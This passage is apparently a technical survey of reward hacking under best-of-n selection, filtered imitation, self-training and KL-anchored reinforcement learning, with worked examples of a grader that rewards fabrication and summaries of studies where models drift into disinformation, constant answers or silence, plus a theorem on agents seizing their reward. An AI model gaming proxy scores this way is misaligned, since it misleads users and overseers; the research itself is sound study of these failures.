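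Best-of-n makes no answer more than n times as likely, which limits how fast this problem can grow. If the scorer's average squared error is ε² on the model's ordinary answers, it is at most nε² on the winners, so the average error on the winners is at most √n × ε. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) combine this kind of error with a second term that shrinks as n grows, because more drafts are more likely to include a good one. Best-of-n does best where the two terms balance. They also prove that in the worst case the loss grows in proportion to √n.

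Their experiments show that the effect of selection depends heavily on the scorer. They drew up to 8,192 answers per question from several open models and selected among them with four reward models. The table below shows the change in accuracy, relative to sampling a single answer, for Mistral-7B on GSM8K (grade-school math problems) and MATH (competition problems). The "cautious" columns are for a corrected method.

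| Scorer (parameters) | GSM8K, best-of-n | GSM8K, cautious | MATH, best-of-n | MATH, cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion) | −12% | +4% | −20% | +10% |
| Gemma-RM (2 billion) | +22% | +25% | +47% | +46% |
| Llama-RM (3 billion) | +58% | +57% | +133% | +130% |
| ArmoRM (8 billion) | +64% | +53% | +102% | +91% |

Across these comparisons, best-of-8,192 did worse than a single sample only with OASST, the smallest scorer. With the others it helped, often a lot, although a smaller n might have helped even more. Math problems also suit best-of-n because an answer is either right or wrong. Huang and colleagues expect best-of-n to do worse under finer standards, such as whether every step of a proof is correct.

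*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) used the same four scorers with three open models of 2 to 7 billion parameters, varying n from 1 to 1,024 on math and multiple-choice questions. It also tested a 1.4-billion-parameter model on general requests, with a reward model trained on human preferences as the judge. More samples helped at first, but in many pairings of model and scorer, best-of-n began to lose accuracy before n reached 1,024, even as the scorer's ratings kept rising. In others, such as Llama-3-3B with Llama-RM on multiple-choice questions, best-of-n remained a good strategy.

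Khalaf and colleagues took 60,000 answers to one prompt and designed a scorer to be accurate except on its top 5%, where a higher score meant a worse answer. From about n = 50, a softer form of selection gave about 10% more true quality than ordinary best-of-n. At n = 50, ordinary best-of-n picks an answer from the faulty top 5% in 92% of cases.

They also present a theorem, named "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", that true quality either moves in one direction as n grows or reverses direction exactly once. This allows quality to keep rising forever, so the theorem doesn't show that a downturn is inevitable. They also state it for any bounded measure of quality, which is too broad. Suppose that, from the lowest score to the highest, 90% of answers are worth 5 points, 9.9% are worth 8, 0.099% are worth 0 and the top 0.001% are worth 10. Average quality then rises from 5.3 at n = 1 to 7.6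 at n = 30, falls to 0.5 at n = 5,000 and approaches 10 at n = 1,000,000. For best-of-n, the result holds if true quality changes direction at most once as the score rises.

### Light-tailed and heavy-tailed errors

Suppose again that a score U is the sum of true value V and an independent error X. How much we can infer about V from an extreme score depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

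If quality V and error X both follow the standard bell curve, a score of 10 most likely comes from a V of 5 and an X of 5. That combination is about 72 billion times as likely as a V of 0 and an X of 10, because a value of 10 is so improbable. High scores therefore still indicate high quality. But if X has a heavy tail, with the density of large errors falling only as 1/x⁴, a V of 0 and an X of 10 is about 17,000 times as likely as an even split. Nearly all the highest scores then come from huge errors on answers of ordinary quality.

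*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves general versions of this. If the error's tail is heavy enough compared with V's, the average V of the options that meet the required score falls back to the average before selection as that score rises. If the error's tail is light enough and V has no upper limit, the average V rises without limit.

They then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. The scores of a 7-billion-parameter model looked roughly bell-shaped on text generated by a language model. The scores of a 1.4-billion-parameter OpenAssistant model also looked roughly bell-shaped on random strings of tokens, but the larger model's scores on random strings were harder to classify.

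This is only mildly reassuring, because the theorem for light tails assumes that the error is independent of quality, and Kwa and colleagues think real errors probably aren't. The clerk's grader is never off by more than 30 points, so its errors have no heavy tail, yet best-of-100 is a disaster because all the errors fall on the worst answers. The OASST scorer that reduced accuracy in Huang and colleagues' experiments is also an OpenAssistant model with 1.4 billion parameters, so light-tailed scores on random text evidently don't guarantee safe selection.

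*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) treats selection as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answers and the highest-scoring wrong ones. Suppose there are equally many of each, and both sets of scores follow bell curves. Correct answers average 1 with a standard deviation of 1, and wrong answers average 0 with a standard deviation of 2. Among answers that score 1, correct ones outnumber wrong ones by more than two to one, but among answers that score 4, wrong ones outnumber correct ones by six to one. Correct answers score higher on average, but picking the top score from enough samples still favors wrong answers because their scores are more spread out.

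### Ways to correct best-of-n

The simplest correction is to choose n well. Khalaf and colleagues propose HedgeTune, an algorithm that takes a sample of answers with both proxy and true scores and finds the n that maximizes average true quality. For the clerk, with fabrications worth −20 points, it should pick n = 2. HedgeTune needs true scores only once, for calibration, but somebody has to supply them, perhaps with a better and more expensive judge.

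Soft best-of-n picks one of the n drafts at random, with probability proportional to e raised to λ times its score. A λ of zero reproduces the original model, and a very large λ gives ordinary best-of-n. Suppose the clone's 16 drafts are 14 candid answers, one vague answer and one fabrication. Ordinary best-of-16 always returns the fabrication, while the soft version with λ = 0.5 returns it 16% of the time and the vague answer 0.3% of the time. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, find that softening helps especially when the scorer is poor.

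Huang and colleagues' cautious method, inference-time pessimism, makes an answer's chance of selection grow in proportion to how far its score exceeds a threshold, instead of exponentially. With a fixed caution setting, its guarantee does not weaken as n grows. For Mistral-7B on the two sets of math problems, it turned the losses with OASST into gains but reduced the gains with ArmoRM. Results for other models varied. On MATH, Phi-3-Small still lost about 2% of its accuracy with OASST, compared with 5% under best-of-n. Phi-3-Mini gained 27% with ArmoRM, compared with 22% under best-of-n. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) also uses pessimism and leaves the scorer unchanged. It notes that an older remedy, combining several reward models, reduces reward hacking without eliminating it.

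Best-of-Tails adjusts its caution for each question. It estimates how closely the top scores bunch near the maximum, and shifts from exponential weights toward proportional ones as the bunching increases. (Hsu and colleagues call such bunching a "heavy tail", which is not what Kwa and colleagues mean by the term.) In Hsu and colleagues' tests, it usually did as well as or better than the fixed strategies. They warn that the estimate can be unreliable with fewer than about 50 samples.

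Best-of-Tails and a warning sign for oversampling proposed in the tail competition paper both use only the scores, so they take little effort to use. But a pattern of scores can only suggest that the scorer is wrong. The clerk's grader would produce exactly the same scores if every fabrication and every candid answer swapped true values. *Whether or Where?* (2026), which also studies the tails of scores, presents its method as a check to run before deployment, together with independent verification of the answers.

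### The case for a small n

Defenders of imitation can accept all this and still argue that a little selection is fairly safe. The operator knows n and can lower it at any time without retraining the model. If the model takes some disastrous action in one of every million samples, best-of-16 takes it at most 16 times in a million. The operator can also measure how selection affects a known fault by comparing how often it appears in all the samples and in the selected ones.

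A limit on KL divergence protects against rare outputs much less than best-of-n does. Suppose a model produces a certain output once in a billion answers, and training raises this to 1% of answers while leaving the relative frequencies of all other outputs unchanged. The KL divergence from the original model is only about 0.15 nats, less than the formula gives for best-of-2. Yet best-of-2 could at most double the output's probability, to two in a billion. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) finds that, for a broad class of heavy-tailed scores, the expected score under best-of-n can grow only as a power of log n, so best-of-n avoids the severe failures possible when only a KL penalty restrains training.

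These limits are most useful for faults that are very rare to begin with. The clerk fabricates in 1% of answers, and raising that to almost 15% is a serious problem even though it is within the limit. The factors also multiply when selection is repeated, as they do for a quantilizer, so choosing among 16 drafts for each of five messages can make a particular conversation about a million times as likely. The limit covers only selection from a fixed model, so if the company trains the clone on the selected drafts, the limit then applies to a higher starting rate of fabrication.

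## Training on filtered demonstrations and on the model's own output

Training on log loss moves a model toward the frequencies in its data, whatever produced those frequencies. If someone selected the data for high scores, training moves the model toward behavior that scores well, even though the score never appears in the loss.

Suppose the support company trains a clone on only the 10% of its clerk's answers that the grader scored highest. Those answers are 90% candid and 10% fabricated, so the clone with the lowest loss fabricates ten times as often as the clerk. The optimization happened when the company filtered the answers, before training began. An engineer who read the training code would see ordinary behavior cloning, and one who compared the clone with its training data would find a perfect match.

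This clone is a quantilizer with q = 0.1, trained the same way as those in Carey's game experiments. Cloning on curated data is the predominant way to fine-tune language models, according to *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning* (Qin and Springenberg, 2025). The data often comes from the model itself. In rejection sampling, as Lambert describes it, a model writes answers to a set of prompts, a reward model ranks them, and developers fine-tune the original model on the top ones. Lambert adds that little has been published on how developers choose the prompts and the reward model.

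### How filtered imitation becomes reinforcement learning

Instead of discarding answers, the company could weight each one by its score. If w(a) is the score of answer a, the loss becomes

−Σ p(a) w(a) ln q(a),

which is lowest when q(a) is proportional to p(a) × w(a). *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) describes this objective as log loss measured against a reward-weighted version of the data. With the grader's scores of 10 for a fabrication, 8 for a candid answer and 2 for a vague one, the weighted clone is candid 96.3% of the time, vague 2.4% and fabricates 1.3%. If a fabrication is really worth −20 points, the average true value rises from 7.18 to 7.48, so this mild selection helps. Keeping each answer with a probability of one tenth of its score would produce the same clone.

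Suppose the model being trained produces the answers, and each one either succeeds (R = 1) or fails (R = 0). The slope of the model's success rate is the average of R × ∇ln q(a) over its answers, where ∇ is the slope with respect to the model's parameters. The log loss on the successful answers is the average of −R × ln q(a) over all its answers, divided by the success rate. Reducing that loss therefore changes the parameters in the same direction as increasing the success rate.

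*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) proves this for tasks with many steps. When a model trains on its own successes, the first update is a step of REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm in reinforcement learning. If engineers collect new answers after every update, the whole procedure is REINFORCE. If they instead keep training on the same successes, the model's output frequencies approach those in the fixed dataset and go no further. A single round of filtering therefore applies limited optimization pressure, but constantly refreshing the data removes that limit.

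Qin and Springenberg connect the two methods in another way, which also works when someone else supplied the data. Since x is never less than 1 + ln x, the model's expected reward satisfies

Σ q(a) R(a) ≥ Σ p(a) R(a) [1 + ln (q(a)/p(a))].

Only the term Σ p(a) R(a) ln q(a) on the right depends on the model, and it is the filtered log loss with its sign reversed. Reducing the loss therefore raises a lower bound on the expected reward. The bound equals the expected reward when the model matches the unfiltered data, but can fall well below it as the model moves away from that data. Qin and Springenberg reweight the examples to tighten the bound, which makes fine-tuning behave more like reinforcement learning. Their model solved 66.7% of the problems on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition. The general idea appeared earlier, in Eysenbach, Kumar and Gupta's *Reinforcement learning is supervised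 learning on optimized data* (2020).

Russo also shows that exact training on successes makes cautious changes to the policy. It gives the largest first-order improvement possible within a limit on χ² divergence, a measure of distance that heavily penalizes making rare actions common. Under a χ² limit of 1, an action's probability can rise from one in a million to about 0.1%, compared with about 9.5% under a KL limit of 1 nat. The policy also changes very little when the choice of action hardly affects success. If two options succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time and the policy picks each equally often, one round of training raises its success rate from 50% to only 50.005%.

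Russo proves that exact training on successes cannot lower the success rate, but this guarantee covers only what the filter counts as success. If success is a proxy, training raises the true value of the policy's choices when the proxy and the goal are positively correlated across its current actions, and lowers it when they are negatively correlated. For the clerk's answers, the correlation is positive at first, because candid answers score higher than vague ones on both measures. Once the vague answers are gone, only candid answers and fabrications remain, and the correlation is negative because the grader prefers the fabrications.

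### Asking for a high score

Developers can also train on all the data, label each example with its score, and ask the model for a high score when they use it. Decision Transformers, a family of models for games and robot control, work this way. By Bayes' rule,

P(a | high score) = P(a) × P(high score | a) / P(high score).

A perfect model asked for an answer in the top 10% therefore behaves like a clone trained only on the top 10%. The company could train on the clerk's complete record and still get a system that fabricates 10% of the time, because asking for a top-10% answer has the same effect as filtering the training data.

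Setting the required score too high can select lucky choices over good ones. Russo gives an example with 100 gambling machines. One pays 0.9 on average and nearly always pays close to that. The other 99 pay 0.5 on average, but their payouts are often near 0 or near 1. The good machine pays more than 0.9 about 58% of the time, compared with about 20% for a typical one of the others, so selecting payouts above 0.9 favors the good machine. But it pays more than 0.99 only 1.5% of the time, compared with about 6% for the typical other machine. A policy that imitates choices followed by payouts above 0.99 will therefore tend to avoid the best machine. This is a Goodhart effect even though the score measures exactly what the player wants, because a single high payout is only a proxy for a good choice.

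If a user requests a score higher than any in the data, the data doesn't determine what the model will do. *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tested such requests on a simulated walking robot. With good training data, one method remained reliable, but with poor data its performance soon dropped. *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (2022) concludes that the approach is promising when actions have predictable results and the data is good, but is unlikely to be a general solution.

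### Repeated training on the model's own best answers

Selection accumulates when a model trains on its own selected output. Suppose the company has its clone write 16 drafts per question, keeps the one the grader scores highest, and refits the clone exactly to the selected drafts. Each draft from the new clone is like the best of 16 original drafts, so the best of 16 new drafts is like the best of 256 original ones. With n drafts per question, the clone after k rounds matches best-of-n^k sampling from the original.

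| Rounds at n = 16 | Equivalent selection from the original clone | Fabrications | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 1% | 7.18 |
| 1 | Best of 16 | 14.9% | 3.84 |
| 2 | Best of 256 | 92% | −17.9 |
| 3 | Best of 4,096 | Nearly 100% | −20 |

The clone fits its training data perfectly in every round. A small n only slows the build-up of selection, since eight rounds at n = 2 also amount to best-of-256. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024), from Google DeepMind, uses this build-up deliberately. It trains a model to match its own best-of-n output and then repeats the process, so that a small n has the effect of a large one without drawing all the samples a large n would require.

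People can apply the same pressure without meaning to train a model. The image generator Midjourney offers four pictures for each request, and users choose one to enlarge. The dataset JourneyDB contains the enlarged pictures, so a model trained on it learns from the users' choices. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) models this process. A user sees K outputs and picks one, with the probability of picking each proportional to e^r, where r is how much the user likes it. The next model trains on the picks by maximum likelihood.

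When K is large, each round multiplies an output's probability by e^r, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. After t rounds, the probability is proportional to its original value times e^(tr). Reinforcement learning from human feedback with a KL penalty of strength β makes it proportional to the original value times e^(r/β), so t rounds of curation give the same result as that method with β = 1/t, without anyone building a reward model or calculating a reward. Ferbach and colleagues prove that, for any K above 1, repeated curation drives the expected value of e^r to the highest level available from the first model and its variance to zero, so the model ends up producing only the outputs that users like best.

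If users choose among many of the clone's drafts in proportion to the grader's scores, the first round produces the score-weighted clone, which fabricates 1.3% of the time. The average true value peaks at 7.49 after two rounds. By round 10, the clone fabricates 9.4% of the time and the value has fallen to 5.4. By round 20, it fabricates 49% of the time and the value is −5.7.

Mixing in real data can stop this if the selection is mild. If half of each round's data is a fresh sample of the clerk's own answers and selection is in proportion to score, fabrications settle at about 1.4%. With best-of-16 instead, they settle at 50.5%, because almost every selected answer is a fabrication. A rare fault stays rare if the share of selected data, multiplied by the factor by which selection increases the fault, is below 1. That product is about 0.65 for selection in proportion to score and 8 for best-of-16.

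Ferbach and colleagues prove that real data can keep the model's drift bounded, although the average reward still rises above its starting level. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) found that a limited amount of real data did not protect an image model from people who deliberately picked misleading examples. The curators' tastes may also change as they see more of the model's output. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) shows that whatever has an early advantage can then dominate, but enough reference data leads to a single stable outcome.

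The calculations for the clerk assume that the grader never improves. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) simulated repeated reinforcement learning and found that overoptimization shrank from round to round as the updated reward models became more accurate. The improvement leveled off after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained. *Spend Wisely* (2025) filtered synthetic data with a reward model and found that performance rose and then fell when each round used the same amount of data. Increasing the amount each round usually gave steadier gains.

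### The model's own vote as a score

Some developers score a model's answers by how much they agree with each other, which requires no human labels. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model for mathematics, answer each problem 32 times. Answers that matched the most common one received a reward of 1, and the rest received 0. They trained the model on these rewards with a refinement of REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning algorithm, so the method is closely related to repeatedly imitating the majority answer.

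At first this worked about as well as training on the correct answers, and at its peak it roughly doubled the original model's accuracy on held-out competition problems. On the hardest of three training sets, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. The model had learned to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. Its reward jumped as its accuracy fell, because the reward was based on how often its answers to a problem matched each other.

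*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports an even clearer case. After 846 steps of training on science problems with this reward, a smaller Qwen model correctly worked out that the answer to one problem was 68.4 grams of sugar, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to a problem about a spinning wheel, and both answers earned full reward. *Co-rewarding* (2025) found that three Qwen models declined sharply under majority voting. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) includes a proposition that this reward drives the probability of the model's most likely answer toward 1, whether or not that answer is right.

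Shafayat and colleagues found several remedies. They could stop training at the peak by checking accuracy on a small set of problems with known answers. Training on only the easiest third of the problems greatly delayed the collapse. Taking the majority answers once from the original model, instead of updating them during training, made training much more stable and worked about as well, because the model could no longer raise its reward by changing the majority answer. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) says it is still unclear when training without labels works, and that some reported gains may come from spurious rewards or from test problems leaking into the training data.

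### Moloch's Bargain

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested whether an audience's approval can make models more deceptive. Two open models with 8 billion parameters each, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, wrote sales pitches for electronics, statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. For each product, candidate or story, a model wrote two messages, and 20 people with different personas, all simulated by GPT-4o mini, voted for the one they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model on the winners with ordinary log loss, which is one round of best-of-2, a very mild form of selection. GPT-4o checked messages from before and after training for harmful content, and human evaluators validated its checks.

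| Share of messages with the fault | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.91% | 1.43% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Populism in elections | 26.69% | 30.01% | 23.02% | 24.45% |
| Disinformation in elections | 5.70% | 6.97% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.66% | 3.97% | 7.78% | 6.64% |
| Encouraging unsafe behavior on social media | 1.60% | 1.69% | 0.98% | 1.24% |

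Nine of the ten rates rose, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. The exception was Llama's rate of social media disinformation. In a second version, the models also learned to predict the audience's comments, and Qwen's rate of social media disinformation reached 4.79%. Real people preferred the sales pitches from this version of Llama to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons.

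Exact best-of-2 sampling can at most double the rate of any fault, but disinformation in Qwen's social media posts became 2.4 times as common. If the test used one post for each of the 1,024 held-out stories, about 17 posts contained disinformation before and 41 after, so the excess over doubling could be chance. It could also come from imperfect imitation, since a model that learns a general habit of exaggerating may exaggerate more than its examples do.

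The experiment supports the claim that filtered imitation can increase deception, but it doesn't show how much of the increase came from the audience's votes. El and Zou compared the trained models only with the originals. A comparison with models trained on randomly chosen messages would separate the effect of selection from that of training. Qwen's sales pitches are a reason for caution, because misrepresentation rose by 57% while the trained model beat the original in just over half of the contests.

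### Retraining without a score

Training repeatedly on unselected output also changes a model. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, call this model collapse. Rare outputs disappear first, and later the model may bear little resemblance to the original. The main cause is that a finite sample can miss rare outputs by chance. For example, if a clone trains on 100 of its predecessor's answers and none is a fabrication, it never learns to fabricate, and neither do its successors.

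If each generation trains only on a limited sample of the previous generation's output, one kind of answer eventually takes over. Shumailov and colleagues show that each kind's probability of taking over equals its original frequency. The clerk's line of clones therefore has a 90% chance of ending up always candid, a 9% chance of ending up always vague and a 1% chance of ending up always fabricating. Averaged over many such lines, the rate of fabrication stays at 1% in every generation. Curated retraining also destroys variety, but there the highest-scoring kind of answer takes over.

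Shumailov and colleagues also fine-tuned a language model with 125 million parameters on Wikipedia text, then trained each successor on text from the model before it. The models got worse at predicting real text, though only slightly when each generation also trained on 10% of the original data. Later generations produced more text to which the first model assigned high probability, along with some that it would never have produced. The models generated text by beam search, which favors likely sequences, so this wasn't a pure test of training on unselected output, and some of the lost variety may have come from selection for likelihood.

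Other researchers think collapse is easy to avoid. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, count eight definitions of "model collapse" and point out that many alarming results assume developers delete all earlier data after each round. They consider the loss of rare material a more realistic concern. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found no collapse when synthetic data accumulated alongside real data instead of replacing it. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that accumulating data prevents collapse for sufficiently well-behaved models, but that some models can still collapse severely.

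### A test for any dataset

To tell whether training on a dataset puts pressure on a proxy, one can check whether a score affected what went into the dataset, and how strongly. The score may be a reward model's rating, a vote or a user's choice.

| How the score affected the data or the request | Most that one round can multiply any behavior's frequency |
|---|---|
| Not at all (a random sample) | 1 |
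| Someone kept the top fraction q | 1/q |
| Someone kept the best of n | n |
| Someone weighted examples by score | Highest score divided by average score |
| The user requests an outcome with frequency p | 1/p |

The factors multiply over repeated rounds, and each kind of situation has its own factor. If the company keeps 10% of all answers but only 1% of the answers to hard questions, a fault on hard questions can become 100 times as common.

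A filter with a low limit can still achieve a lot. If a fact-checker removed every fabrication from the clerk's record, 99% of the answers would remain, and none of them would become more than about 1.01 times as likely as before. Discarding a few bad examples applies far less pressure than keeping only a few that look excellent.

The table also omits pressure on the people who produced the data, such as the clerks' bonus. The most useful evidence about a filter is the material it rejected, because comparing that with what remains shows which behaviors the score favored. If the company deleted the rejected answers without counting them, nobody can calculate the limit.

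## Using an imitator to restrain a reward optimizer

Developers who train an imitator further on a reward often penalize the model for moving away from the original imitator. They hope the model will gain the abilities that reward can teach while keeping the restraint it copied from people.

### The KL penalty

The usual objective is

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ imitator),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy under this objective makes each answer's probability proportional to the imitator's probability times e^(reward/β). Here is what happens when the anchor is a perfect clone of the support clerk. The grader again gives 10 points to a fabrication, 8 to a candid answer and 2 to a vague one, and a fabrication is really worth −20.

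| Penalty strength β | Fabrications | KL from the clone (nats) | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 1% | 0 | 7.18 |
| 4 | 1.8% | 0.04 | 7.38 |
| 1 | 7.6% | 0.18 | 5.87 |
| 0.5 | 37.8% | 1.14 | −2.57 |
| 0.25 | 97.1% | 4.34 | −19.2 |

The policy does slightly better than the clone when the penalty for diverging from it is strong, but fabricates almost every time when the penalty is weak. Even if the clone imitates humans perfectly, the policy can still make an existing human fault more common.

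The penalty works better against actions the clerk never takes. Insulting a customer would make KL(policy ‖ clerk) infinite, so no reward would be large enough to offset it. A limit on total variation distance doesn't give this protection. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proves that under such a limit, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximize the reward. With a limit of 0.1, the policy would move ten percentage points of probability to fabrications, or to insults if those scored higher.

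Some developers have stopped using the penalty. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, cite the teams behind the GLM-4.5 and Olmo models, who dropped it when training on rewards that come from fixed rules. The penalty slows training and may not improve results. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites others who consider it too conservative for long chains of reasoning. Ackermann and colleagues warn that dropping it is riskier when the reward comes from a learned model.

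### Close to the imitator, far from the person

In practice the policy is anchored to a clone, a model trained to imitate the clerk, rather than to the clerk. Cohen and colleagues use an example with two outcomes to show why this matters. Suppose the clerk never grants a refund without checking the order, but the clone does so 1% of the time. The clone is still a good imitator by log loss. If the policy is identical to the clone, KL(policy ‖ clone) is zero but KL(policy ‖ clerk) is infinite.

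A reward optimizer can also amplify the clone's mistake. If unchecked refunds earn a high score, the optimizer can go from issuing them 1% of the time, as the clone does, to always issuing them, with a KL divergence from the clone of ln 100, or about 4.6 nats. Its divergence from the clerk would be infinite, because the clerk never issues unchecked refunds.

With more data, the clone would learn that the clerk always checks orders. But Cohen and colleagues' main theorem is about situations where more data hardly helps.

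### After the first unprecedented event

The theorem concerns the universal predictor, which gives short programs more weight. Here it imitates people whose actions make up the start of its record. The theorem states that if an event occurs that has never happened before and takes few bits to describe, some policy can then earn nearly the highest possible reward while staying within a small KL budget for the rest of its life. The budget depends on how many bits it takes to describe the event, the reward function and a number that sets the target reward, plus a constant. It doesn't depend on how safely the people behaved or how long the policy runs.

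For example, we can add an instruction to every program that predicts the clerk: from the millionth conversation on, do whatever earns the most reward. The altered programs make the same predictions as the originals until then, so earlier data can't lower their weight relative to the originals. If the instruction takes 20 bits, they have at least 2^−20, or about a millionth, of the originals' weight. The imitator must therefore give this reward-seeking behavior a probability of at least about one in a million. A policy that adopts it has a total KL divergence from the imitator of at most 20 × ln 2, or about 14 nats. A real instruction would be longer, because it has to include a way to search for good plans, but its length would still count only once toward the total.

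The imitator's uncertainty is reasonable, because its data includes no example of the clerk handling a millionth conversation. The imitator also has to assign more probability to simple possibilities than to complicated ones, and "get the most reward" is a simple description of behavior. A pure imitator would act on this possibility about one time in a million, but a reward optimizer can choose it deliberately.

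More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have yet to occur. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest such event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare the problem to that of self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

The theorem is alarming only if nearly maximal reward is dangerous. Cohen and colleagues think it could be, because a capable agent might get it by taking control of its own reward. The danger also depends on the agent being clever enough to find such a policy. No computer can run the universal predictor, so the theorem can't establish that a neural network has the same weakness.

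### A teacher that stops talking

Cohen and colleagues looked for a milder version of the problem in Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model that had not been fine-tuned. Mixtral played a student in a written conversation, and a policy anchored to Mixtral played the teacher. After each student reply, another model rated how positive the reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the teacher received that rating as its reward. Each episode lasted 256 tokens.

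A fixed penalty per token was hard to tune. Either it stopped restraining the teacher once the teacher found a high-reward strategy, or it was so strong that the teacher never learned anything. The researchers instead built a policy that could not exceed a set KL budget over the whole episode. They trained three teachers with a budget of 20 nats and four with 10 nats, and discarded one of the 10-nat teachers because it got much less reward than the others.

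The teachers learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5, and empty messages are so short that many such rewards fit into one episode. The 20-nat teachers also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more. The 10-nat teachers had too small a budget to make that switch or reliably keep the student silent, but they used almost all of it to shift toward the same behavior.

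Most of the divergence from Mixtral came in the first few replies. After several silent turns, Mixtral predicts more silence, so a teacher that stays silent adds very little divergence. In longer conversations with the same total budget, empty replies were about as frequent as in shorter ones for the 10-nat teachers and more frequent for the 20-nat teachers. A budget of 20 nats over 1,000 tokens is only 0.02 nats per token, which looks strict, but the policy can use it all at the start and change everything that follows. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to watch the total divergence rather than the divergence per token.

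GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts. The table shows how often it preferred each teacher.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats against Mixtral | 11.3% to 88.7% | 4.0% to 96.0% |
| 10 nats against Mixtral | 15.3% to 84.7% | 29.0% to 71.0% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% to 82.3% | 14.3% to 85.7% |

If a policy always does something and stays within a budget of 10 nats, the anchor must give that behavior a probability of at least e^−10, or 1 in 22,026. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 conversations in the training data has a teacher who repeatedly answers a student with silence. If they are right, the policy was further from the people who wrote the data than from Mixtral. But they didn't count such conversations, and web text contains plenty of broken transcripts.

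The experiment is good evidence that a reward optimizer can push an imitator into a simple, unhelpful pattern with only a small KL divergence, but it is weaker evidence for the theorem. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that silence's simplicity does not come from earning the most reward, so they did not confirm that nearly optimal policies tend to be simple. The experiment also did not produce a catastrophe.

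### An anchor that asks for help

To fix this, they suggest replacing the anchor with the cautious imitator that Cohen, Hutter and Nanda proposed in 2021, which asks for help when it is unsure. It keeps a set of plausible explanations of the demonstrator's behavior and assigns each action the lowest probability it has under any of them.

Suppose the chance that the clerk issues an unchecked refund is 0%, 1% or 3% under three equally plausible explanations of the clerk's behavior. An ordinary Bayesian imitator averages these to 1.3%, so a policy can make unchecked refunds certain while diverging from the imitator by 4.3 nats. The cautious imitator assigns 0% to unchecked refunds and 97% to checked ones, and asks for help the other 3% of the time. Because it assigns 0% to unchecked refunds, any finite limit on divergence from it rules them out.

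The general proof is short. If the true explanation is in the set, the cautious imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator does. Any policy is therefore at least as far from the imitator as from the demonstrator, so a policy that stays within a given distance of the imitator also stays within that distance of the demonstrator. The true explanation stays in the set with high probability if the imitator is slow enough to discard explanations. Cohen and colleagues describe this as a change from "don't do anything I wouldn't do" to "don't do anything I mightn't do".

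Nobody knows how to build this imitator efficiently, so the researchers could not test it. Using several models in place of the full set of explanations might be a start, but the researchers hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the models cover every relevant possibility. In unfamiliar situations, the explanations may disagree so much that the system can only ask a person, who must be available to answer. The probability of asking falls over time, since the sum of its cubes is finite. The remedy also does not correct the clerk's own faults. Because the clerk sometimes fabricates, the optimizer can still make fabrications more common.

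A commenter on *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, a forum post about the paper, objected that the plan works only until someone wants an AI to do something people can't. Another argued that rewards may generalize further than behavior, since a person can reward a cure for malaria without recognizing the steps as things they might do. Cohen and colleagues accept part of this criticism, and expect their approach to allow performance somewhat beyond human level but short of the best an unrestrained optimizer could achieve.

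### When the reward has heavy-tailed errors

The KL penalty can also fail with a perfect anchor. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the anchor's scores have a heavy tail, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the anchor. Their work on heavy-tailed scores also applies to best-of-n.

Suppose the chance of a score above t is 1/t³ for every t ≥ 1, so the average score is 1.5. A policy can raise that chance to 10/t for a chosen t without changing the relative probabilities among scores above t or among the rest.

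| Threshold t | Anchor's chance of exceeding it | Policy's chance | Policy's average score | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 10% | 16.3 | 1.06 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1% | 16.5 | 0.15 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10^15 | 0.01% | 16.5 | 0.002 |

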